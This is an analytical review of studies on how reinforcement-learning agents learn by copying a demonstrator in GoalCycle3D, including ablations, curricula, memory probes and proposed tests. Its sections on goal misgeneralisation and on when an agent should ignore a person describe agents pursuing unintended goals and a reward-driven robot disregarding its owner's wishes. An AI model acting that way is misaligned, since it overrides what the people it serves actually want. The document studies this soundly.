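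Methods that learn to predict future reward have much the same problem. If the reward has always been zero, the network can predict it perfectly by always outputting zero, without distinguishing an open door from a closed one.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the network a second objective: to predict its next view of the game from its current view and action. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual views. When an expert is in view, the network can't predict well without predicting where the expert will go, so watching the expert changes the weights even when the novice earns nothing. The objective does not reward copying, so a novice that loses points by following someone can still learn to stop.

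They trained five agents under each condition:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone, with next-view prediction | All stop after one tile |
| With experts, no additional objective | All earn at most one point |
| With experts, reproducing the current view | Better |
| With experts, predicting the next view | Best on average |

Agents needed both the experts and the additional objective to succeed. The successful agents learned to wait while an expert tested the tiles and took the penalties, then follow once the order was clear. Most of the agents with next-view prediction outscored their experts this way.

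Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely, with some agents reaching expert level and others learning nothing. The paper is also inconsistent about which runs beat the experts. According to the main text, most of them used next-view prediction, but according to a caption, four of the five runs with the other objective beat the experts. Whichever is right, if four of five runs succeed with an additional objective and none of five succeed without it, chance alone would produce a difference that large in that direction about one time in 42.

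The explanation also doesn't quite fit the experiment, which does not directly test the case in which reward is always zero. In GoalCycle, the first tile always earns the novice a point, but the novice gets stuck because exploring further loses points.

### How the attention loss works

Bhoopchand and colleagues used a narrower objective, which was to predict only the other player's position rather than the whole scene. At each step, a small additional network takes the output of the agent's memory and the agent's current action, and estimates the other player's 3D position relative to the agent. The program compares this estimate with the position sensor's reading and adds up the absolute errors. If the bot is four metres ahead and three to the right, and the network places it five ahead and one to the right, the error is 1 + 2 = 3, ignoring the rescaling that the program applies.

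Training reduces this error by adjusting both the additional network and the layers that feed it, including the memory. The agent's memory therefore comes to hold the bot's position, and the part of the network that chooses movements can use that information too. The agent can then learn from reward to follow the bot.

The attention loss is particularly valuable because the agent's sensor rays are widely spaced, so the bot may register on very few of the 196 rays, or on none. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that agents trained without this loss treated the bot as background noise.

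*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also reports tests of variations on the prediction loss. Predicting the bot's current position worked better than predicting a past or future one. Giving the loss more weight made the agent attend to the bot more, and the team settled on ten times the weight of the main objective. Adding noise to the target positions made little difference.

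The loss applies only when the bot is visible, and it doesn't include the bot's earlier positions. It trains the agent to keep track of the bot, but the agent has to learn from reward to remember the route.

Earlier work suggests that some agents don't need such a loss. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Borsa and colleagues placed agents in a grid maze with a scripted expert. According to the GoalCycle3D preprint, these agents learned to find and follow the expert purely from the reward for reaching the goal. After training in a four-room maze, they could follow an expert through a nine-room maze without further training.

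Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the need for an attention loss depends on how much the expert stands out from its surroundings. This explanation would fit a simple maze, but the two projects also used different training algorithms and tasks. In Multi-Agent Craftax, an auxiliary loss brought no clear gain, but there was little room for improvement.

### Memory and dropout

To remove memory, the team replaced the recurrent layer with an ordinary layer of the same size. The new layer responds only to the present, so the agent can't recall a demonstration. This follows from the design without an experiment, because once the weights are fixed and the sensors report only the current scene and the last reward, the agent has almost nowhere else to store the demonstrated order.

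The agent's score of zero is more surprising, because following a visible bot does not obviously require memory. The gaps between the sensor's rays may again be the reason, since an agent without memory would lose track of the bot whenever it slipped between two rays. If so, the agent needs memory both to keep track of the bot and to remember the order, and we can't tell from the zero score how much each contributes.

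Dropout gives the agent a reason to remember the order of the spheres. At each step, the program switches the bot between visible and hidden with a small probability. For the best agent, this probability was 20 in 1,800 at the start of training, so each visible or hidden period lasted 90 steps on average, roughly the time a bot takes to travel between spheres in a 32-metre world. ADR later varied the average between 45 and 900 steps. The bot is hidden about half the time, so an agent that can only follow it misses about half the points available to one that remembers the order.

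Without dropout, the agent earned points sooner because it could always rely on the bot, but it ended up with a lower CT in training and on the probe tasks. The team presents this agent as equivalent to the previous best method, by Ndousse and colleagues, but it only approximates that method because it uses a different learning algorithm, sensor and auxiliary loss.

As in the recall test, the difference may come partly from practice at acting alone, not just from having to remember. Training a third agent with the bot present throughout half of its episodes and absent from the rest could separate these effects. This agent would get as much practice alone, but would never have to continue something it had just been shown.

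Results from the two earlier projects suggest that this agent would learn to solve the task without an expert, but not to remember and repeat what an expert had shown it. When Borsa and colleagues phased out the expert over the course of training, their agent learned to solve the nine-room maze alone. They did not produce an agent that could repeat a route after the expert left partway through an episode.

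Ndousse and colleagues followed one agent that, after about 500,000 episodes, depended on experts and did badly alone. They then switched its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. The agent learned to do well alone and could still use experts when they were available, but it too could not recall a demonstration within an episode. A direct comparison in GoalCycle3D would be stronger evidence because it would keep everything else the same.

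### What the curriculum contributes

An agent that can't yet follow the bot gets little reward in a large world full of obstacles, so it has little chance to learn that following the bot increases its reward. This is probably why the agent that started in the hardest worlds hardly learned. With ADR, the agent instead learned to follow and remember in small worlds, and the worlds became harder as it improved.

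The agent that trained on a random mixture met relatively few easier worlds. The curriculum controls seven settings. If the program draws each one independently, the chance that all seven fall in the easier half of their ranges is (½)^7, or one in 128, so most worlds would be hard in at least one way. This agent matched MEDAL-ADR on some tasks but not most, and reached only half its CT.

These results are good evidence for increasing the difficulty gradually, but they do not show that the increase has to be automatic or that CT has to control it. The team could have tested this by raising all seven settings on a fixed timetable. If the agent did equally well, a much simpler curriculum would be enough.

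### Are the ingredients minimal and sufficient?

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their ingredients a "minimal sufficient" set. The set is sufficient if an agent with all of them acquires the ability, and minimal if removing any one prevents this. The evidence supports the claim only for this game and this learning algorithm.

The team regards all five ingredients as necessary only for following and recall in complex worlds. An agent without dropout still learns to follow, and one without ADR still learns to follow and remember in a small world. The team acknowledges that the ability can emerge without ADR.

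Removing an ingredient also doesn't show whether something else could replace it. Predicting the whole scene, as Ndousse and colleagues did, might have worked in place of the attention loss. The team didn't ablate every part of the agent either. For example, it did not report retraining without the previous step's reward as an input, so it is unclear whether the agent needs this feedback to learn to recall a demonstration.

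Comparing studies can show that some features are unnecessary. In the original GoalCycle, agents gradually turned from red to blue as they earned rewards, so novices could see who was successful. GoalCycle3D agents have no such color cue, yet they learn from the bot. They may not need one because their only companion in training is an expert.

The averages over ten runs leave some uncertainty too. If none of ten runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). Very different outcomes can also produce the same average. The agent with the random mixture of worlds could have reached half the CT of MEDAL-ADR in every run, or matched it in five runs and learned nothing in the other five. The first would suggest that the method produces a weaker ability, and the second that it produces the full ability unreliably. Ndousse and colleagues plot every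 run, which lets readers see such differences.

The team gives a qualified "no" to the question of whether the recipe would be sufficient outside GoalCycle3D, because it depends on several features of that game. The team considers memory clearly necessary and dropout probably essential for recall, but suggests that a simpler recipe without the attention loss could work in a simple enough environment or with a powerful enough learning algorithm. An entirely different set of ingredients might work outside deep reinforcement learning.

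### Reading the agent's memory

Retraining reveals little about how a finished agent works, so Bhoopchand and colleagues also examined the memory of trained agents. The memory layer produces 512 numbers at each step, one for each unit, or artificial neuron. They ran each agent for 200 episodes in which the bot left at random times, and recorded these numbers along with whether the bot was present. They then trained a classifier, a small separate network, on 70% of the data to predict from the numbers whether the bot was present, and tested it on the rest.

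The classifier assigned each neuron a weight according to its importance. The team called any neuron with a weight above 0.05 a "social neuron". Because the weights add up to 1, at most 19 neurons could qualify, but together the social neurons accounted for more than 90% of the total weight.

The classifier was accurate for MEDAL and MEDAL-ADR but not for the agent trained without the attention loss, and that agent had no social neurons. The team concludes that the loss is at least partly responsible for social neurons. This is plausible, since the loss trains the memory to carry the bot's position. But the agent without the loss had also failed to learn the task and had no use for information about the bot. Any agent that learned to follow might develop social neurons, with or without the loss.

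The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. The team seems to have shuffled individual steps before splitting the data, so the classifier could have trained on one step and been tested on the next, when the agent's memory had barely changed. Assigning each whole episode to either the training set or the test set would have been stricter.

The team then made what it calls causal interventions. It randomised the values of the social neurons and measured the classifier's accuracy again, then did the same with all the other neurons while keeping the social neurons unchanged. The classifier could detect the bot reliably from the social neurons alone.

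However, the team changed only the recorded data it gave the classifier. The agent had already finished playing, so its behaviour could not change. The interventions show which neurons in the memory carry information about whether the bot is present, but not whether the agent uses this information to decide what to do.

This matters because the memory's output goes both to the part of the network that chooses movements and to the part that predicts the bot's position for the attention loss. The social neurons might exist mainly to help with that prediction. They also don't contain what a demonstration is meant to teach, because a signal that the bot is present is the same whatever order the bot shows.

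The team also found a "goal neuron" by looking for neurons whose activity varied strongly over an episode. It becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while the agent is inside, with a slight dip in activity just before the agent leaves. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests that the neuron anticipates reward. But the neuron has the same limitation, because it responds to entering a sphere and does not identify which sphere comes next.

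### Changing the memory while the agent plays

A tester would have to change the social neurons while the agent is playing to find out whether they affect behaviour. The bot could demonstrate the order for 900 steps, then walk away from the spheres but stay visible. From then on, the tester would hold the social neurons at the values they normally have when the bot is absent. If the agent uses these neurons to decide between following the bot and recalling the order, the change should make it stop following and continue the cycle alone more often.

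As a control, the tester should make changes of a similar size to the same number of other neurons, to check whether any disturbance has this effect. It would also help to change only the signal that goes to the part of the network that chooses movements, because the memory's output feeds back into the memory at the next step, and changing that feedback could damage the agent's recall of the route.

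A different intervention could test whether the agent's memory contains the demonstration. The tester would run two episodes in the same world, with the bot showing opposite directions of the same cycle. After the bot leaves, the tester would wait until the agent is in the same sphere in both episodes, then copy its full memory state from the first episode into the second. If the agent then follows the direction shown in the first episode, the copied state must have determined its choice. Both directions earn the same reward, so the agent would have no incentive to switch back.

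The tester should also copy the memory between two episodes with the same demonstration, to check that copying alone does not disrupt the agent. If this control works, the tester could copy smaller groups of neurons to find which ones determine the direction. Neither version of the GoalCycle3D study includes such an experiment.

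## When the demonstrator is wrong or no longer needed

Throughout training, the GoalCycle3D agent played beside a bot that knew the correct order, so copying the bot reliably earned points. A tester can make copying unreliable by using a demonstrator that gets the order wrong. The agent can also stop needing a demonstrator if the task is so easy that it learns to solve it alone.

### A bot that shows the wrong order

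*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a plot of an episode in which the bot visits the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps, then stays but switches to an incorrect order. The agent follows it into the wrong spheres. In the episode mentioned earlier, the bot shows an incorrect order and disappears, and the agent keeps following that order on its own. Each plot covers a single episode, so they show that the agent can behave this way but not how often it does.

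The episode with the disappearing bot is good evidence of copying, because an agent searching for reward would have little reason to settle on an order that brings penalties. The agent also kept going after the bot disappeared, which it would not have done if it could only follow.

In the other episode, the agent followed the bot's incorrect order and took the penalties, even though it had probably retained the correct one by step 900, since in the recall test it kept to the correct order after the bot left. During training, a visible bot was never wrong, so the agent had little to gain from trusting its memory over the bot.

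### What copying a wrong order costs

The same behaviour is a fault if the aim is to earn reward, and the scoring rules determine how serious it is. With four goals, every wrong cycle contains two correct moves and two incorrect ones, so repeating it earns nothing overall. With five goals, the cost varies:

| Order shown (five goals) | Number of such orders | Points per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All five moves correct | 1 | +5 |
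| Three moves correct | 5 | +1 |
| Two moves correct | 5 | −1 |
| No moves correct | 1 | −5 |

These figures are calculated from the rules, not reported in the study. The two directions of a cycle count as one order, and the guaranteed point for the first sphere is left out.

An agent that copies an incorrect five-goal order receives a penalty by the fourth sphere at the latest, because no such order contains more than two correct moves in a row. The network receives that penalty as an input on the next step. An agent that closely follows a correct bot should receive no penalties, so even one is a reason to doubt the demonstration, and a penalty at the same place on every cycle is a strong reason.

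### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, and kept the bot visible for the whole episode. The agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a player acting at random.

Shah and colleagues plot the scores without stating them in the text, but the rules allow a rough estimate of how many points an agent loses by following a wrong order. In a flat world 32 metres across, a bot running the correct order of a five-goal game averaged 23.5 points. An agent that moved at the same pace in the worst order would earn a point for the first sphere and lose one for each sphere after it, finishing at about −21. If it entered one sphere and then stood still, it would finish at 1.

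Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. They say a system has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal, and do not assume that it has desires.

Their explanation is that training could produce either an agent that visits the spheres in the correct order or one that imitates its partner. When the partner is always right, the two behave alike and earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the partner is wrong.

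They contrast this with a failure of ability. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, but it lost very little. The agent with the anti-expert lost far more because it was still good at crossing the terrain and reaching spheres.

The anti-expert test may not fully fit Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. They would have liked the agent to notice its first penalty, stop following the anti-expert and explore until it found the correct order. But the agent's low solo score suggests that it was poor at exploring. Still, Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well, and the agent may meet that standard.

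The bot that went from correct to incorrect halfway through is a cleaner case, although it is only one episode. The agent had probably retained the correct order by then, so it could have done well just by no longer following the bot, without exploring.

### Clumsy demonstrators and mistaken ones

The agent copes better with a demonstrator that moves erratically than with one that shows the wrong order. It could follow the bot with up to 50% random noise in the bot's movements, and remember the route with up to 30%. The noise disturbed the bot's path but not the order it was demonstrating. A random swerve on one cycle is unlikely to recur on the next, so repetition makes the order clearer.

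Repeating the demonstration does not help when the bot shows the wrong order, because it makes the same mistake each time. A consistently wrong demonstration is just as clear as a correct one to an agent that ignores its penalties. Even if the agent is very good at finding a steady pattern in noisy demonstrations, it may therefore learn the wrong order.

People make both kinds of mistake. Someone who is new to the controls may take a wobbly path to the right sphere, while someone who has misremembered the order may walk smoothly to the wrong one. They may also get most cycles right and slip once. To find out how the agent handles an occasional slip, a tester could have the bot show three cycles and vary which of them are correct:

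| Cycles shown | Agent repeats the latest | Agent repeats the most common | Agent uses its rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong | Wrong order | Right order | Right order |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Right order | Wrong order | Right order |

The wrong cycles should all use the same wrong order. In a large world, the bot completes only about two and a half cycles in 900 steps, so the demonstration would have to last longer than that.

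### Four phases of training

The opposite problem arose when the team trained an agent on one easy kind of task without ADR. The game had four goals in a flat, empty world, 16 metres across according to the preprint and 20 according to the published article. Training passed through four phases:

| Phase | What the agent does | CT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns to move and explores | Low | Little improvement |
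| 2 | Follows the bot | Rises to 0.75 | Rises |
| 3 | Remembers the order after the bot disappears | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
| 4 | Finds the order without the bot | Falls towards 0 | Keeps rising |

CT falls in the last phase because the solo score has caught up with the other two scores.

With so few goals, an agent that can search well gains very little from the bot's information. A perfect reasoner finds a four-goal order with one penalty in two games out of three and none in the rest. A penalty scores two points less than a correct move, so searching loses only about 1.3 points on average, compared with the 20 or so that the bot averaged even in a 32-metre world.

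Following the bot also makes the agent travel farther than it needs to, because the bot goes to the centre of each sphere. In a 16-metre world the spheres are four metres wide, so an agent that turns back at the edge saves up to two metres on the way in. Once the agent can search well, it may gain more from choosing its own path than from anything it could learn from the bot.

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe copying as a bridge to this independent ability because agents trained without a bot never learned it. But those agents trained on five-goal games, where visiting spheres at random earns nothing on average. Random visits earn some reward with four goals, so an agent training alone would have more reason to keep visiting spheres and might eventually learn to search. The team would have to train an agent alone on the same four-goal game to show that the bot was necessary.

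### Keeping the bot's advantage

Reinforcement learning preserves a habit only while the habit helps the agent earn reward. If the agent can find the order alone, watching the bot no longer helps, and further training no longer reinforces the ability to learn from it. The team therefore had to keep the tasks hard enough that the bot always had a useful advantage, which they call maintaining an "information asymmetry" in the preprint. They say they avoided the fourth phase for expediency, because they wanted to study copying, and that the independent behaviour deserves further work.

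They did this with ADR. In one run, ADR controlled only the size of the world. When CT was above 0.8, it raised the upper limit on size one metre at a time, from 16 to 37 metres. CT climbed to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, and the agent never entered the fourth phase.

CT is low both for an agent that is struggling to learn from the bot and for one that no longer needs it, and ADR makes the tasks easier in both cases. If an agent did become independent, this would also make searching alone easier. The curriculum works only if the tasks get harder before the agent learns to do without help. A safer rule would also use the agent's solo score and make the tasks harder when that score was high.

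The curriculum may also have made the agent worse at handling wrong demonstrations. To reject a bad order and still do well, an agent needs another way to find the correct one. Agents developed that ability in the fourth phase, which the team designed its best agent's training to avoid.

### When an agent should ignore a person

The GoalCycle3D agent copies because copying raised its own reward in training. It has no separate tendency to do what people show it. It therefore relies on a person only for useful knowledge that it lacks, but because it learned this reliance in training, it may keep copying a person who is mistaken. If training continues after copying stops raising its reward, the agent may stop copying altogether.

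The agent in the fourth phase became more efficient than the bot, so following the bot would have lowered its score. An agent should ignore help it doesn't need when its reward captures everything the person cares about and it is right to think that it can manage alone.

The reply fails when the person has a preference that the reward leaves out. Both directions of a goal cycle earn the same points, but a person might want the agent to go one way, perhaps to keep out of someone else's path. An agent that finds the order on its own would match the demonstrated direction only about half the time. It would have an excellent score, but by the measure used in the two-option test, it would have stopped copying.

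A more serious problem arises when the reward is wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for every object it puts away, and its owner shows it that the papers on the desk should stay where they are. Following the demonstration would earn the robot less reward, so an agent that copies only when copying increases its reward would ignore it. The owner would want the robot to copy anyway, as the agent did in the wrong-order tests, where copying lowered its score and looked like a fault. Whether copying is good depends on whether the demonstration or the reward better reflects what the person wants, and the agent can't tell which from its reward.

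The reply also fails when the agent misjudges its own ability. An agent may have learned to manage alone in familiar surroundings and then meet a problem it can't solve. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent from the fourth phase five- or six-goal games with the bot present. If it went back to copying, its CT would be near 0 in easy games and high in hard ones. If it kept searching alone and did badly, it would have lost the ability to use help, not just the need for it.

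Finally, searching alone does little harm in GoalCycle3D because an agent loses only one point for a mistake. Mistakes can be more harmful elsewhere, so a robot that can work out by trial and error which cleaning products are safe to mix should still use a warning from someone who knows.

### Training with imperfect demonstrators

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect this to teach an agent when to copy, whom to copy and when to explore alone, known as selective social learning. Neither version of the study tests the idea.

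Shah and colleagues provide some support from a different game, in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and did not have this problem. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know in advance which kinds of variety will matter.

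Ndousse and colleagues report that their agents follow experts only when doing so is rewarded. The players' changing colours may have helped the agents judge whom to copy.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, went further by training agents with deliberately unreliable demonstrators. They wanted each generation of agents to learn from the previous one and improve on it. In one task, the agents had to discover a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, earning a point for each correct digit and losing one for a mistake. In another, based on GoalCycle, they had to visit goals on a seven-by-seven grid in a sequence that did not repeat.

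Each episode of either task had four trials. In the first, the agent could always see the demonstrator. In the next three, the chance of seeing it at any step was two-thirds, one-third and zero. The training demonstrator received hidden information about the task, but the program corrupted some of it. The demonstrator therefore acted purposefully on false information, which makes it more like the GoalCycle3D bot with a wrong order than the bot with noisy movements. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and let each generation watch the one before it.

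The agents improved over the generations. On the digit task, they did better than both the noisy demonstrators they had trained with and agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. An agent that copied everything could not have done this, so the agents must have departed from what they saw at least sometimes.

On the digit task, agents made less progress over the generations when their training demonstrators were too accurate, which Cook and colleagues attribute to relying too much on others. Agents whose demonstrators were too random did not learn to use others well. On the grid, where an agent first has to find and follow the demonstrator, the best results came from demonstrators that were more accurate but still imperfect. Even then, scores usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the agents were mostly or entirely alone. The results are averages over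 ten runs, mostly presented as plots.

These results suggest that agents can learn to improve on a faulty demonstration, which the GoalCycle3D agent failed to do. They are much weaker evidence that agents can learn whom to copy. On the grid, the program chose the best member of the previous generation as the demonstrator. On the digit task, agents saw all three members, but the program sorted them by performance. An agent could do well by learning that the first member in the list was usually best, without judging anyone's behaviour. The experiment also does not separately measure how often agents copied good and bad demonstrators.

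Other recent work addresses parts of the problem. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) argues that a robot with several teachers should work out which one is best for each outcome, as students do with teachers of different subjects. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) considers imperfect demonstrators in a simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

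*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns from one set of expert recordings and another of undesirable ones. It performed well with as little as a single undesirable recording, while two earlier methods made little use of such recordings. But the algorithm is given recordings already sorted into good and bad, and that sorting is the hard part for an agent that has just met an unfamiliar demonstrator.

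An agent that doubts a demonstration could also stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) analyses this option mathematically for an imitator that moves to an environment where actions have different effects. The imitator has full recordings of an expert in the old environment, but for the new one it has only the sequence of situations the expert passed through. The paper's algorithm aims to stop rarely in the old environment and to perform nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. The paper doesn't address whom to imitate, but stopping early would have prevented most of the GoalCycle3D agent's losses with the anti-expert.

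### Choosing the mix of demonstrators

Adding some bad demonstrators to GoalCycle3D's training might not be enough to make the agent selective. Suppose a fraction q of the demonstrators show the correct five-goal order and the rest show a wrong order at random. The 11 wrong orders lose an average of 5/11 of a point per cycle, so an agent that copies everyone earns

5q − (5/11)(1 − q)

points per cycle. This is positive whenever q is above 1/12. Even if half the demonstrators were wrong, indiscriminate copying would earn about 2.3 points per cycle, while copying only the reliable half and otherwise standing still would earn 2.5. The agent would gain very little by learning to tell them apart.

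If the unreliable demonstrators always showed the worst order, indiscriminate copying would be worthwhile only when more than half the demonstrators were reliable. But an agent trained only with these extreme cases might fail to recognise an order with just two mistakes. It would be better to include several kinds of error and make the tasks easy enough for the agent to find the correct order after rejecting a bad one. The agent could then earn almost five points per cycle with either kind of demonstrator, so it would have a much stronger reason to be selective about whom it copies.

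### Scoring reliable and unreliable demonstrators separately

To test selectivity, the program could choose a reliable or an unreliable demonstrator at random for each five-goal episode. Both kinds should move the same way, so the agent can't identify the unreliable ones by their speed or style. The demonstrator would leave after a fixed time, and the tester would record whether the agent's first complete cycle matched the order and direction shown. The tester would calculate the proportion of matches for each kind of demonstrator.

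The table shows what different agents would do if half the demonstrators were reliable and the others showed random wrong orders:

| Agent | Matches reliable demonstrators | Matches unreliable demonstrators | Points per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everyone | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Copies reliable demonstrators, otherwise stands still | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Copies reliable demonstrators, otherwise finds the order | 100% | 0% | Nearly 5 |
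| Ignores everyone and finds the order | 50% | 0% | Nearly 5 |

The score alone barely separates the first two agents and can't separate the last two. The direction of the cycle distinguishes an agent that trusts a reliable demonstrator from one that ignores everybody and happens to find the same order. The tester should also count how often an agent fails to complete a cycle, since an agent that stands still and one that chooses a different order would both have a match rate of zero.

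Some types of error should appear only in the test. For example, the agent could train with demonstrators that are wrong from the start, then be tested with one that goes wrong halfway through. The researchers could also recruit people, give some of them an incorrect order without telling them it is wrong, and record their demonstrations. These people would believe they were right, so they might move more confidently than people asked to pretend.

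A selective agent could make the opposite mistake and reject a person who is right. The tester could check this by occasionally feeding the network a false penalty during a correct demonstration. If a single false penalty made the agent permanently abandon the demonstrated order, people would struggle to guide it wherever its reward signal was unreliable.
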